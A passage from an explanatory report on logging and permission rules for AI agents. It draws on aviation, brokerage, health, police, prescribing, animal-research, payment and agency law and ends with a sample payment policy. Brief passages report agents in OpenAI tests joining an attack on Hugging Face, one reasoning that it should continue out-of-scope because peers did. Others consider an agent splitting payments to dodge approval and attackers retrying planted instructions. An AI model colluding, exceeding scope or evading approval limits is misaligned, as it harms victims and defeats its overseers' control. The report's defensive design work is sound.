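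Neither rate applies directly to an agent that pays invoices, because both come from hacking tests, which developers often run without the safeguards they add to products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that result, but it is believable that this setup reduces the tendency.

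A rate per run can also mislead when agents influence one another. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and most never appeared on the message board. But of the 533 that had been active there for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because its peers were already taking part. Far fewer agents would probably have attacked anyone if they had run one at a time, with no shared service to write to.

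## Which older laws require actions to be recorded?

Several laws require automatic records of consequential actions by people and machines. Airliners must carry flight recorders. In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4 requires stockbrokers to preserve their records, and the federal health privacy rules require hospitals to record activity in their computer systems. United Nations Regulation 157 requires a recorder in cars that can drive themselves in certain conditions. Article 25 of the European Union's Law Enforcement Directive requires police forces to log how they use personal data.

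| Rule | What people must record | Who keeps it, and for how long | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight recorders | Up to 91 listed measurements, and sound in the cockpit | The airline: 25 hours of measurements, and 2 or 25 hours of sound | Accident investigators, and the airline's safety staff for the measurements |
| Rule 17a-4 | Trades, accounts, agreements and business communications | The broker: three or six years for most records | The SEC, the industry's self-regulatory bodies and state regulators |
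| UN Regulation 157 | Listed events, such as switching the system on | The car stores it, for a period that national law sets | Whoever national law allows |
| US health audit controls | Activity in systems that hold electronic patient data | The hospital or insurer, with no period stated for logs | The organisation and federal health investigators |
| Article 25 | Six kinds of operation on personal data | The police force or its contractor, with no period stated | The force, the data protection regulator and criminal courts |

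### Flight recorders

A plane crash often kills everyone who could explain it. In the 1950s, the Australian scientist David Warren worked on the crashes of the Comet, an early jet airliner, and then proposed recording cockpit sound. In 1960, a Fokker airliner crashed into the sea near Mackay in Queensland, killing all 29 people on board. The inquiry couldn't establish the cause and recommended recorders, which Australia then made compulsory.

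Modern rules specify in detail what a flight recorder must record. The US rule, 14 CFR 121.344, lists measurements numbered 1 to 91, starting with time, altitude, airspeed and heading. The list also includes the pilots' control inputs, control surface movements and autopilot status. The recorder must run continuously from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll.

Two Boeing 737 crashes show how much the choice of measurements matters. United Airlines Flight 585 crashed near Colorado Springs in 1991, killing 25 people. Its recorder stored only five measurements, which didn't include the rudder's position, and the US National Transportation Safety Board initially couldn't determine the cause. USAir Flight 427 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people, and its recorder didn't store the rudder's position either. The board took more than four years to conclude that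 the rudder had probably moved in the opposite direction to the pilot's command, and later reached the same conclusion about Flight 585. In 1997 the US aviation regulator extended the list of required measurements for newly built airliners to 88, including the positions of the rudder and its pedals.

The records helped in both investigations, but the missing field probably delayed the investigators by years. A log that omits which documents an agent had read could cause a similar delay.

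Aviation law also restricts how people may use the records. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Courts and police can still hold people responsible in separate proceedings. In the United States, the safety board may not publish cockpit audio, and nobody may use its accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The regulator doesn't use cockpit recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences.

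The reasoning is that pilots will accept constant recording, and speak openly to investigators, only if the record won't be used against them. This seems plausible, but it is hard to test because almost all airline pilots work under similar protections. The rule may also make it harder for bereaved families to get evidence for a claim.

A continuous recording can also be overwritten before anyone saves it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The jet landed safely, but its cockpit voice recorder held only two hours of audio and kept running, so it recorded over the emergency. Congress responded later that year by requiring recorders that hold 25 hours.

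### Recorders for automated driving

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed while the driver does something else. The driver must take over when the system signals. After a crash, the driver might blame the system and the manufacturer might blame the driver, so the regulation requires a recorder that shows whether the driver or the system was in control. Regulators wrote this requirement in anticipation of such disputes, whereas the early flight recorder rules followed particular disasters.

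The recorder stores events, not a continuous stream. They include:

- the driver switching the system on or off, or overriding it with the steering wheel or pedals;
- the system asking the driver to take over, with the reason;
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre;
- a detected collision or a severe failure.

Each entry has a date, a time accurate to one second and, where relevant, a reason. If several events share a timestamp, the record must still show their order. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version that was running. These details would have helped METR's team, which had to estimate the times of individual actions when it examined the attack on Hugging Face.

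A record this small can show that, four seconds before a crash, the car signalled the driver to take over, but not whether the driver heard the signal. Speed and braking data have to come from other equipment, such as a separate crash recorder.

National law sets how long the data must be kept. A note in the regulation recommends enough storage for 2,500 timestamps, or about six months of use. Germany's road traffic law requires data about changes of control to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The German authorities that handle traffic offences can demand the data, so the record there is partly for assigning responsibility.

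There is little evidence yet on whether these recorders have had any effect, because few cars have approved systems. The nearest evidence is from ordinary company vehicles. Wouters and Bos (2000) compared Dutch and Belgian fleets with and without data recorders and estimated that the recorders reduced accidents by about 20%. The fleets chose to take part, and drivers who knew that their employer could see the data had a reason to drive carefully. Recording an AI agent's actions might similarly affect the people who configure and approve its work, but not the agent itself, because it doesn't fear dismissal.

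### Brokers' records

The SEC's power over brokers' records dates from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which Congress passed after the 1929 stock market crash and the discovery of widespread abuses. Examiners need the records to check whether a broker traded as its customers asked and had the money it claimed to have.

Rule 17a-4 covers much more than trades. According to eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, brokers must keep copies of their business communications for at least three years, including internal memos and any approvals. They must also keep every power of attorney and other evidence that someone has discretion over an account. A broker required to document its risk management controls must keep that document until three years after it stops using the controls. Together these records cover most of what an investigator would want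 to know about an agent's payment: who had authority, who approved a message and which controls applied.

From 1997, the rule also required brokers that kept these records electronically to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. The SEC had meant the rule to suit any technology, but wrote it with optical disks in mind.

Brokers therefore kept two sets of records. They did their daily work in systems that changed with every trade, then copied the data into an unalterable archive that served only to satisfy the rule. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) cites a comment from the investment company Fidelity that examiners typically requested data from the working systems instead of the archive, because the archive was hard to search.

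The 2022 amendments let brokers choose between unalterable storage and an audit trail. The audit trail must record every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, so that an examiner can re-create the original record. Industry groups had asked for general principles instead of either requirement. The SEC refused, but agreed that the old rule had made some firms run a system solely to comply with it.

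The audit trail gives examiners and staff the same usable record, but it depends on the software capturing every change. Unalterable storage depends less on that software, though staff may need a separate record for daily work. The furniture maker could sensibly use an audit trail for its supplier file, which has to change when a supplier moves banks, and unalterable storage for the agent's log, where nobody has a good reason to alter an old entry.

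Neither method ensures that the original entry was true. A broker that chooses unalterable storage must also have a system that shows who is accountable for entering records. Every broker must be ready to produce its records immediately, and must name either a senior executive or an outside party who undertakes to give regulators access. An agent's operator could make a similar arrangement, so that access to the records in a dispute doesn't depend on the goodwill of whoever runs the log.

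Employees can still keep messages out of the record by using another channel. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because staff had discussed business on personal phones, including through WhatsApp, and the firm hadn't kept the messages. The SEC said that such failures had hampered its investigations. The case doesn't show how much fraud complete records prevent, which would be difficult to measure because the rule applies to all US brokers at once.

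### Health records

The US health rule, 45 CFR 164.312(b), is much shorter. It requires hospitals, insurers and others that hold electronic patient data to have some means of recording and examining activity in the systems that contain it, but doesn't specify what details to record. The rule is part of a set of security standards from 2003, which followed from Congress's concern in the 1990s that computerising health records would make them easier to misuse. A separate standard requires organisations to review their logs regularly.

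Logs are especially important in hospitals because a closed list of who may open which records is hard to apply there. A doctor in an emergency may need the record of a patient she has never met, and refusing access could be fatal. Hospitals therefore tend to give staff wide access and check the logs for misuse afterwards.

Logs only help if somebody reads them. In 2017 Memorial Healthcare System, a group of hospitals in Florida, paid $5.5 million to settle a case with the US health department. Someone had used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to open patients' records every day for a year, affecting about 80,000 people. The department found that Memorial hadn't regularly reviewed its activity logs, although it had identified this problem in its own risk assessments for several years.

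The best evidence on whether reviewing logs changes behaviour comes from a large academic medical centre. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) studied 444 employees whom its monitoring software had caught opening patients' records without authorisation. The hospital emailed a warning to 219 of them and did nothing about the other 225. Four of those it warned (2%) did it again, compared with 90 of the others (40%).

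The difference is very large, but the trial wasn't fully randomised, took place at one hospital and followed employees for a limited time. Culbertson also runs a company that sells such monitoring. More importantly, the hospital logged both groups. The trial shows that people stop when they learn that someone has read the log, while the 40% figure suggests that the log did little to deter repeat offences when nobody acted on it. The trial didn't measure how many employees the log had deterred from looking in the first place.

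Asking staff for a reason seems to work less well. Røstad and Edsberg (2006) studied the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system in which staff could override the normal restrictions by giving a reason, and found that they did so far too often for the override to count as an exception. Many of the reasons were standard phrases or uninformative, and the log was so large that searching it for misuse was infeasible. The informative reasons were still useful because they showed where the normal access rules didn't fit the work.

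### Police data and the missing reason

The same problem led the United Kingdom to drop part of its logging law for the police. Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive, in *Chapter IV Controller and processor*, requires logs whenever police collect, alter, consult, disclose, combine or erase personal data in an automated system. For consulting and disclosing, the log must show the reason, date and time. As far as possible, it must also identify the person who consulted the data and anyone who received it.

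The logging rule is aimed at police staff who look people up for private purposes. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of an officer suspected of using the Police National Computer to check on a neighbour, relative or friend. The directive allows the logs to be used only for self-monitoring, criminal proceedings, protecting the data and checking that processing is lawful. According to the explanatory notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025), self-monitoring includes internal disciplinary hearings. The police logs therefore exist partly to establish blame, whereas aviation law tries to keep blame out of accident investigations.

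Many police systems couldn't meet the requirements. The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Data Protection Act 2018 (Transitional Provision) Regulations 2023* (2023) explains that some ready-made systems couldn't record the reason for each search, or to whom an officer had disclosed data and why. The alternative was to record this on paper. The government gave systems from before May 2016 three more years, until May 2026, to comply where the effort would be disproportionate. Twelve EU countries had also postponed the deadline for their older systems.

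The UK then removed the duty to log a reason. Section 82 of the 2025 Act deletes the words "justification for, and" from the two relevant rules. The change took effect on 20 August 2025, according to Magrath's *Data Use and Access Act 2025*. Police must still log the date and time and, as far as possible, the people involved.

In the explanatory notes, the government justified the change by arguing that someone misusing a record is unlikely to enter an honest reason, and that police systems are hard to adapt. The Home Office wrote that misconduct investigators rarely used the recorded reasons. The government's *Data (Use and Access) Bill factsheet* (2024) estimated that the change would save up to 1.5 million hours of police time and about £42.8 million a year. That works out at about £28.50 an hour, so the £42.8 million is probably mostly the value of officers' time, not cash that a force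 could spend elsewhere.

The argument about dishonesty is only partly convincing. Suppose an officer looks up her neighbour and gives the number of a burglary case as the reason. An investigator can check whether the neighbour had any connection with the burglary, and the officer can't easily change her story later. The claim that investigators rarely used the reasons is more important, but neither the memorandum nor the factsheet gives figures for it.

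The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, criticised the change. In its *Opinion 27/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025), the Board warned that without recorded reasons, police forces and regulators could find it harder to verify that a search was lawful. It asked the European Commission to monitor the effect.

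Campaigners cite cases of misuse. Rights & Security International's *Briefing on the Data (Use and Access) Bill* mentions seven Metropolitan Police officers found guilty of gross misconduct for accessing the data of Sarah Everard, whom a serving officer had murdered in 2021. Statewatch's *UK law changes will make it harder to hold police to account*, written about an earlier bill with the same change, describes an officer arrested after a nine-month investigation and says database logs probably identified her. These cases show why forces need logs, but they are weaker evidence for recording the reason for access, because the user's name and the time, which UK law still requires, may have been enough to find the officers.

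Recording an AI agent's purpose takes people almost no time, because software can copy the task and the name of the person who set it into every entry. If the clerk's task was to process supplier invoices and the agent opened the payroll file, the mismatch would be visible at once. The government's doubts about officers' written reasons apply fairly well to a model's own explanation, but not to a task that the enforcement point records.

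### Choices for an agent's log

A flight recorder captures everything because nobody knows in advance which second will matter, and it limits the volume by erasing old data. An agent's operator could similarly keep the full contents of every call for a short period and preserve them only after someone reports a problem, which would leave less private data in storage. But airlines usually know about a crash immediately, while Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest breach, so a 30-day recording would have erased the evidence. A safer approach would be to keep a brief entry for each call for much longer, and to save the full contents automatically after a refusal, an alert or a high-value payment.

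A fixed list of fields lets outsiders easily test a recorder and compare records from different makers, but it can become outdated, as the early flight recorder lists did. The general duty in the US health rule still applies when technology changes, but it gives hospitals little help in deciding what to record, and a hospital may learn only after a breach that its choice was inadequate. The EU AI Act's logging articles also rely mainly on general duties. For agents, lawmakers could require a few fixed fields, such as the person, task, tool, arguments, rule and result, and let the deployer decide what else to record.

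The question of blame is harder, because a log of an agent's actions also records what the people around it do. If the furniture maker disciplines its accounts manager whenever the log shows a hasty approval, she may start leaving each request open for a minute without reading it, and the log will become less informative. But if the firm never uses the log against anyone, a clerk who deliberately approves false invoices escapes punishment. US aviation has a workable compromise. Airlines voluntarily collect flight data and share it with the regulator, which uses it for enforcement only in cases of crime or deliberate wrongdoing.

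A similar rule might encourage AI companies to report incidents sooner. But it should not cover the victims' own claims, because an organisation whose systems an agent has broken into may have no other way to find out what the agent took.

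## Which older laws require permission first?

Older laws require people to get permission in three main ways. A closed list names the permitted means, such as the medicines that some nurses may prescribe, and leaves each use to the person's judgement. A licence for a programme of work approves a purpose and the procedures that serve it, as with animal experiments in Britain. The third kind of permission covers a single act, such as one payment or one prescription. If someone acts without permission and an outsider has relied on them, the law of agency determines who bears the loss.

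### A closed list: what nurses may prescribe

In the UK, regulation 214 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, *Sale or supply of prescription only medicines*, forbids anyone to supply a prescription-only medicine without a prescription from an "appropriate practitioner". Doctors may prescribe any such medicine, but community practitioner nurse prescribers, typically district nurses and health visitors, may prescribe only those in Schedule 13. In March 2014 that schedule, *Prescription only medicines for which community practitioner nurse prescribers are appropriate practitioners*, had 13 entries, mostly laxatives and treatments for worms and thrush.

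A longer list, the NHS Business Services Authority's *Nurse Prescribers' Formulary for Community Practitioners* (2026), covers everything these nurses may prescribe for NHS patients, including skin creams, nicotine patches and dressings. The Secretary of State for Health sets the list in England, and the Welsh Ministers set it in Wales. Some entries also limit the amount, much as the furniture maker's policy caps each payment. For example, a nurse may prescribe ordinary paracetamol tablets only in quantities of up to 100.

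Pharmacists enforce the limits on what each type of prescriber may prescribe. Community Pharmacy England's *Who can prescribe what?* (2013) advises pharmacy teams to check these limits because the NHS doesn't pay for disallowed prescriptions, so the pharmacy loses money if it gets the check wrong. The nurse is also responsible. Under the Department of Health's *Extending Independent Nurse Prescribing within the NHS in England* (2004), a nurse could prescribe only for a patient she had assessed, and was accountable for every prescription she issued. In primary care, her prescription pad carried her own identifier number.

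Changing such a list can be slow. New Zealand has a similar list, and its nursing regulator invited applications for additions in December 2019 and proposed 52 medicines to the government in August 2020. The Ministry of Health's *Consultation on Proposed Amendments to the Specified Prescription Medicines List* (2021) was still summarising responses the following year.

Under Regulation 214, the UK also accepts prescriptions from health professionals in approved countries. The regulator must review each approved country and profession at least every three years, which helps keep approvals from going out of date. A firm could review its approval of each tool in the same way, preferably much more often.

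### What happened when the list grew

Nurses in England gained wider prescribing powers in stages. According to the Department of Health, the first pilots began in eight general practices in 1994. In 2001 ministers announced an Extended Formulary, which let trained nurses prescribe from a longer list of medicines, but only for specified medical conditions. By 2004 nurses needed at least three years' experience to take the course, which included at least 26 taught days and 12 days of practice with a supervising doctor. The professional register then showed who had passed, and employers could further narrow the list of medicines.

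Northern Ireland's Public Health Agency acknowledged in its *Guide to implementing nurse and pharmacist independent prescribing in NI* that the formulary had limited some nurses' ability to prescribe within their clinical areas. After a consultation in 2005, the Committee on Safety of Medicines recommended that suitably trained nurses be able to prescribe any licensed medicine for any condition within their competence. According to the Scottish Government, ministers agreed, and the regulations changed in May 2006.

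Public Finance's *Go-ahead given for prescribing nurses and chemists* (2006) reported that about 7,000 nurses were prescribing from a limited list, and that doctors had dropped their opposition after "stringent" controls were introduced. Controlled drugs such as diamorphine stayed off limits at first, and community practitioner nurses kept their short formulary. The others were now limited mainly by their own competence, which had been tested on a course and for which they answered to a regulator.

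Studies of the wider powers are fairly reassuring. *Implementation of independent nurse prescribing in UK mental health settings* describes an assessment of 100 recorded consultations, about half with nurses and half with pharmacists. Reviewers rated 79% to 93.5% of decisions appropriate on nine of ten criteria. The tenth, choosing the cheapest of equally useful drugs, scored lowest at 69.5%. A separate review of nurses' case notes from emergency and sexual health services judged the prescribing safe in 99.4% of cases.

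*Collaborative Primary-Care Workforce Models* cites a larger review of 46 studies, in which patients of nurse and pharmacist prescribers had similar blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar to patients of doctors. But some of the studies didn't report adverse events, and error rates are still uncertain enough that *Prevalence and types of prescribing errors made by non-medical prescribers* plans a new review of them. The research also compares nurses with doctors or rates their decisions, rather than comparing them with equally trained nurses who had to keep to a short list, so it can't show how many errors the list prevented.

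### A licensed programme: experiments on animals

The *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* controls the work done on animals rather than the instruments used. A list of approved instruments would do little to control experiments, because a researcher can use the same syringe in a trivial study or an important one. The Act applies to procedures that may cause an animal at least as much pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm as a properly inserted needle. A similarly concrete threshold could help define a consequential action for an AI agent.

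Section 3 of the Act originally set three conditions for a regulated procedure:

- the researcher holds a personal licence for that kind of procedure on that kind of animal;
- the procedure is part of a programme of work specified in a project licence;
- both licences specify the place.

*The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012* (2012) changed the ban on unlicensed procedures so that only the project licence has to name the place. It also added the word "personally", so the ban now applies to whoever carries out the procedure. According to UKRI's *Use of animals in bioscience research*, research may begin only when the Home Office has granted an establishment licence for the institution, a project licence and a personal licence. The University of Edinburgh's establishment licence lists every area where the work may happen.

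To get a project licence for work on animals, researchers must describe and justify the work in advance. The Home Office grants a licence only if there is no effective way to do the research without animals, according to Understanding Animal Research's *UK animal research regulation*. The expected harm must also be weighed against the expected benefit before the project starts. Once they have a licence, researchers don't ask the Home Office about each injection. They carried out about 2.7 million procedures in Great Britain in 2023, far too many for officials to approve one at a time.

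All the conditions have to hold at once. A researcher with a licence to take blood from mice can't take it from a rabbit. She also can't take it from a mouse for a colleague's project unless that project's licence covers the procedure. A firm could likewise combine conditions, so that the invoice agent may use the payment tool only for this week's invoices and only from the accounts system. An ordinary closed list would let the agent use the tool for any task. A condition equivalent to "personally" would stop the agent from passing its permission to another agent it had started.

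Someone has to describe the work before it begins, which makes it difficult to change course. If early results point to a different procedure, the researchers need an amended licence, and an agent that finds an unexpected problem would similarly have to stop and ask. Approval also depends on a forecast of harm and benefit, so for the most severe projects the Home Office has to review afterwards what the work achieved and how much the animals suffered. A firm could do the same for an agent's task by using an action log to compare what the agent did with what the approver had expected.

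### Approval of one payment

European Union law ties a person's approval of an online payment to its exact details. The second Payment Services Directive requires "strong customer authentication", which uses at least two of three things: something the payer knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. Article 5 of Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389 adds "dynamic linking", which works like this:

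1. The bank's software shows the payer the amount and the payee.
2. She authenticates, and the software generates a code specific to that amount and payee.
3. The bank accepts the code only if both still match what she agreed to.
4. Any change to the amount or payee invalidates the code.

This stops malicious software from changing the account number after the payer approves the payment. Each code also works only once. An AI agent's approval prompt needs the same protection against changes after approval.

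For a batch of payments, the code has to match the total amount and the specified payees, so the accounts manager could approve a week's invoices at once. On a literal reading, however, moving £500 from the varnish supplier to the timber supplier would leave the code valid, because neither the total nor the list of payees would change. A firm that lets an agent prepare batches should link the approval to each payment's amount.

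The rules exempt some payments, partly to spare people constant prompts. For example, a bank may skip strong authentication for an online payment of up to €30, provided that such payments haven't exceeded either €100 in total or five in a row since the last time it was applied. Regular payments of the same amount to the same payee need strong authentication only when the payer sets up or changes the series.

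The evidence suggests that the rules reduce fraud, though it doesn't isolate the effect of dynamic linking. In 2024 the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported lower fraud rates for payments with strong authentication, especially card payments. Card fraud was about ten times as common when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the requirement may not apply, but those payments may also be riskier for other reasons. Authentication also can't help much when a fraudster persuades the payer to approve the wrong account, because the code will match the account the payer approved.

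Under Article 72 of the directive, a bank's record that someone used a payment instrument isn't necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment, even if authentication succeeded. The scheme also depends on a person controlling the password and the phone. If the furniture maker gave its agent access to both, the agent could approve its own payments, and the bank's record would look the same as if a person had approved them.

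### One doctor's signature

US rules in force since 2010 (21 CFR Part 1311) allow doctors to prescribe controlled drugs, such as strong opioids, electronically. A member of the doctor's staff may type in the details of a prescription, but only the doctor may authorise it by signing.

The software must first show the prescriber the patient, drug, strength, quantity and directions. She then marks the prescription as ready to sign, and must review and mark it again if anyone changes a required detail. To sign, she uses two of three things: a password, a biometric such as a fingerprint, and a physical device separate from the computer. She can authenticate once to sign several prescriptions, but only if they are all for the same patient and she has marked each one. The software then digitally signs the record, and any change to its contents on the way to the pharmacy makes the prescription invalid.

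The rules protect the credential as strictly as the prescription. The doctor must keep the device in her sole possession and report its loss within one business day of discovering it. If she does not, the authorities may hold her responsible for prescriptions that someone else signs with it. Two people must act before the software gives a new doctor permission to sign, so a single dishonest administrator cannot invent a doctor.

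This division of work would suit an AI agent. The agent could fill in a payment or a contract, and a person who holds the only signing credential could authorise it. But no rule can ensure that the doctor reads the screen before signing. Requiring permission for each act is also practical only when a person can keep up with the number of acts. Automated share orders arrive much too fast for that, so regulators rely on limits that software checks before each order.

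### When an act without permission still counts

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. *Actual authority* is what the principal has allowed the agent to do. It includes express instructions and implied authority, which is whatever the agent reasonably understands those instructions to cover.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose employer tells him at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. He chooses a courier that costs $150, although others charge $100 and $75. He probably had implied authority to do so, because the employer stressed the urgency and set no price. The paper also cites a US case in which authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant extended to arranging their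 housing and transport. A closed list of permitted actions excludes implied authority of this kind.

*Apparent authority* depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal said or did. In the 1964 English case *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties*, a director hired architects for a property company. The board had never appointed him managing director but knew he acted as one. When the company refused to pay, the architects sued and won.

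A company can therefore owe money under a contract that it never permitted. Desai and Riedl explain why this is fair to outsiders. If principals could disown their agents' acts whenever they liked, they would keep the profitable contracts and reject the bad ones, and nobody could safely deal with an agent.

Suppose the furniture maker tells its suppliers that an AI agent will place timber orders by email, and pays for every order for a year. The firm has told the agent to spend no more than £5,000 per order, but no software enforces the limit. The agent misreads the stock figures and orders £12,000 of oak. If the agent were an employee, the supplier could probably hold the firm to the order, because the supplier had good reason to trust the emails and didn't know about the limit. The action log would help the firm find the fault, but it wouldn't be a defence against the supplier.

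A private limit protects the firm only if something enforces it or outsiders know about it. The firm could tell its suppliers that any order above £5,000 needs the finance director's written confirmation. A supplier who ignored that notice would struggle to argue that he reasonably believed the agent had authority, and a fraudster who had planted the instruction to order the oak could not argue it.

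### Does agency law apply to software?

Desai and Riedl think treating an AI agent as an agent in the legal sense would be a mistake, because software can't consent to the relationship. The firm is still responsible for promises made through its software. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law under which automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed it.

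Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a more extreme case in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where software had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The platform reversed the trades the next day and argued that they rested on a mistake, but the court held that the platform had no right to reverse them. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court asked what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. That test suits a program with fixed rules but would be much harder to apply to an AI agent, because its programmers don't choose its individual responses.

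Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, and think that online commerce already solves many of them. In their example, a historian asks an AI agent for a rare book without setting a maximum price. The agent tries to buy a copy that two competing pricing programs have driven up to $24 million, and her card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit. If a smaller purchase went through by mistake, she could dispute it and perhaps get her money back. They add that a seller's software can check a buyer's identity and ability to pay more reliably than a person who has to take a human agent's word.

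This gives more protection against absurd purchases than plausible ones. A credit limit doesn't test whether the historian wanted the book, so a mistaken $900 purchase within her limit would still go through. Businesses often pay by bank transfer, which has no equivalent of a card dispute. The agent could also accept a bad contract by email, with no payment for a bank to check. The firm would still need an enforcement point with its own limits.

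### No licence to lose

Most of these rules depend on a person having something to lose. A nurse who prescribes outside her competence can lose her registration and livelihood, and a researcher who experiments without a licence can go to prison. Human agents who exceed their authority may have to pay for the deal themselves. Desai and Riedl note that software is not aware of such penalties, so the penalties can't discipline it. Developers train models with negative feedback, but that doesn't make the threat of a lawsuit deter a model.

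Other assumptions carry over only partly:

| What the older rule relies on | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| The nurse passes a course, and a register records it | Tests of one version of the model, which an update can make out of date |
| The licensed researcher does the work personally | A separate identity for each agent, provided that copies don't share it |
| The doctor guards her signing device | A credential that the enforcement point holds and the model never sees |
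| The regulator can strike off a nurse | The firm can withdraw the agent's access, but the agent loses no income or reputation |

The law can instead put the duties on the deployer, which does have money and a reputation to lose. The older rules already do some of this. An institution needs its own licence for animal research, and an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that the law on compensation for harm needs targeted changes, not a new system, to hold developers and deployers liable. In his view, AI agents largely resemble traditional products. Proving that a system caused an injury may be hard, but courts face a similar problem in medical negligence, where it is often unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient. He also stresses the difference between people who choose to rely on an AI system, such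 as the driver of an automated car, and those who may not even know about it, such as a hospital patient.

The reply is largely convincing for the furniture maker. The firm chose the agent's tools, set its limits and benefits from its work, so it should normally bear the loss when the agent orders too much oak. The risk of having to pay also gives the finance director a reason to enforce the limit in software. The reply is less convincing if the firm is too poor to compensate its victims, or if nobody can trace the harm to its agent.

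The deployer also can't correct the model. When a regulator strikes off a dangerous nurse, patients are safe from her, but when a firm switches off its faulty agent, other firms' agents keep running on the same model. Only the provider can fix the fault for all of them, so the provider must bear some of the duties too.

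## What changes when actions are cheap to repeat?

Most of the older rules govern acts that take a person time. A clerk keying in 400 payments at two minutes each needs more than 13 hours, and somebody in the office would probably ask what she was doing. The effort limits the number of mistakes and gives other people a chance to notice them, so lawmakers rarely had to limit the number of attempts. An AI agent can request the same 400 payments in minutes at almost no cost, and its owner can run fifty copies at once.

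### How small risks add up

Suppose each payment independently has a 0.1% chance of a harmful result. The chance that 20 payments all go well is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, so the chance of at least one harmful result is about 2%. In general, if each of *n* attempts independently has a chance *p* of harm, the chance of at least one harmful result is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one harmful result | Harmful results on average |
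|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

A clerk who makes a serious mistake in 0.1% of payments might go for months without one, while an agent with the same error rate making 1,000 payments a day would average one a day. To reduce the agent's daily risk of a serious mistake to 2%, the firm would have to cut the error rate fiftyfold, to about 0.002%.

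The same arithmetic helps attackers. Surapani and colleagues point out that a defence that misses a few percent of planted instructions may be good enough to protect the quality of an agent's text, but not to guard irreversible actions, because the attacker can retry. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because the same planted text may fail every time against the same model, so an attacker does better by changing the text after each failure.

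### Copies that fail together

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which changes the risk in a way the formula doesn't capture. For example, two firms might each make 1,000 payments a day with an average error rate of 0.1%. If the first firm's errors are independent, it makes zero, one or two wrong payments on most days, and the chance of more than five is below 1 in 1,000. If the second firm's errors all have one cause, such as a model update that misreads a date format, it gets all 1,000 payments wrong on one day in 1,000 and makes no errors on the rest.

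Both firms average one wrong payment a day. The second has a 0.1% chance of any error on a given day, compared with 63% for the first, but a day with errors could bankrupt it. Real agents probably fall between these extremes. They can also influence one another, as the agents that jointly attacked Hugging Face did.

A low average error rate is not enough to show that a large group of agents is safe, because every copy could fail at once. The firm also has to limit how much it could lose if that happened. A second copy of the model is a weak check on the first, because both may misread the same invoice. A plain comparison of the invoice with the purchase order isn't prone to the same errors.

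### Many small payments

A rule that requires approval for any payment above $500 lets through 400 payments of $500, which add up to $200,000. Similarly, the furniture maker's policy requires the accounts manager to approve any payment above £1,000, but the agent could pay the £4,800 timber invoice in five instalments of £960 without asking her. It might do this without a malicious instruction if it is trying to finish the task quickly and finds that smaller payments go through at once while larger ones wait.

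Banking law has dealt with splitting for decades. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and they must add together the deposits they know one person made in a day. Since 1986, federal law (31 U.S.C. § 5324) has also made it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report, even if the money was earned legally. The daily total applies to someone who makes three deposits of $4,000 at one bank in a day. The ban on splitting also covers someone who spreads them over several days or several banks, but prosecutors then have to prove that she did it to avoid the report. A shopkeeper who regularly banks $9,000 of takings can look like a person evading the report. In 2014, after criticism, the US tax authority said it would generally stop seizing legally earned money in such cases.

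A firm can't rely on proving why an AI agent split a payment, because the model's own explanation is weak evidence. But it can add up the agent's payments more thoroughly than a bank can add up a customer's deposits. All of the agent's payments should pass through the firm's own enforcement point, whereas a bank doesn't see what the customer deposits at other banks.

### Limits on the total

The furniture maker could close the gap by adding these lines to its policy:

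```
PAYMENTS POLICY, VERSION 13
New lines for "request payment":
   d. if payments for this invoice would exceed the amount
      due on it, REFUSE;
   e. if payments to this payee over the last 7 days would
      exceed £1,000, HOLD for the accounts manager;
   f. if payments by all agents over the last 24 hours would
      exceed £20,000, HOLD for the finance director;
   g. if all agents together have requested more than 30
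      payments in the last hour, HOLD for the accounts manager.
```

New line for every tool:
7. After 5 refusals in one task, STOP the task and alert
   the accounts manager.
```

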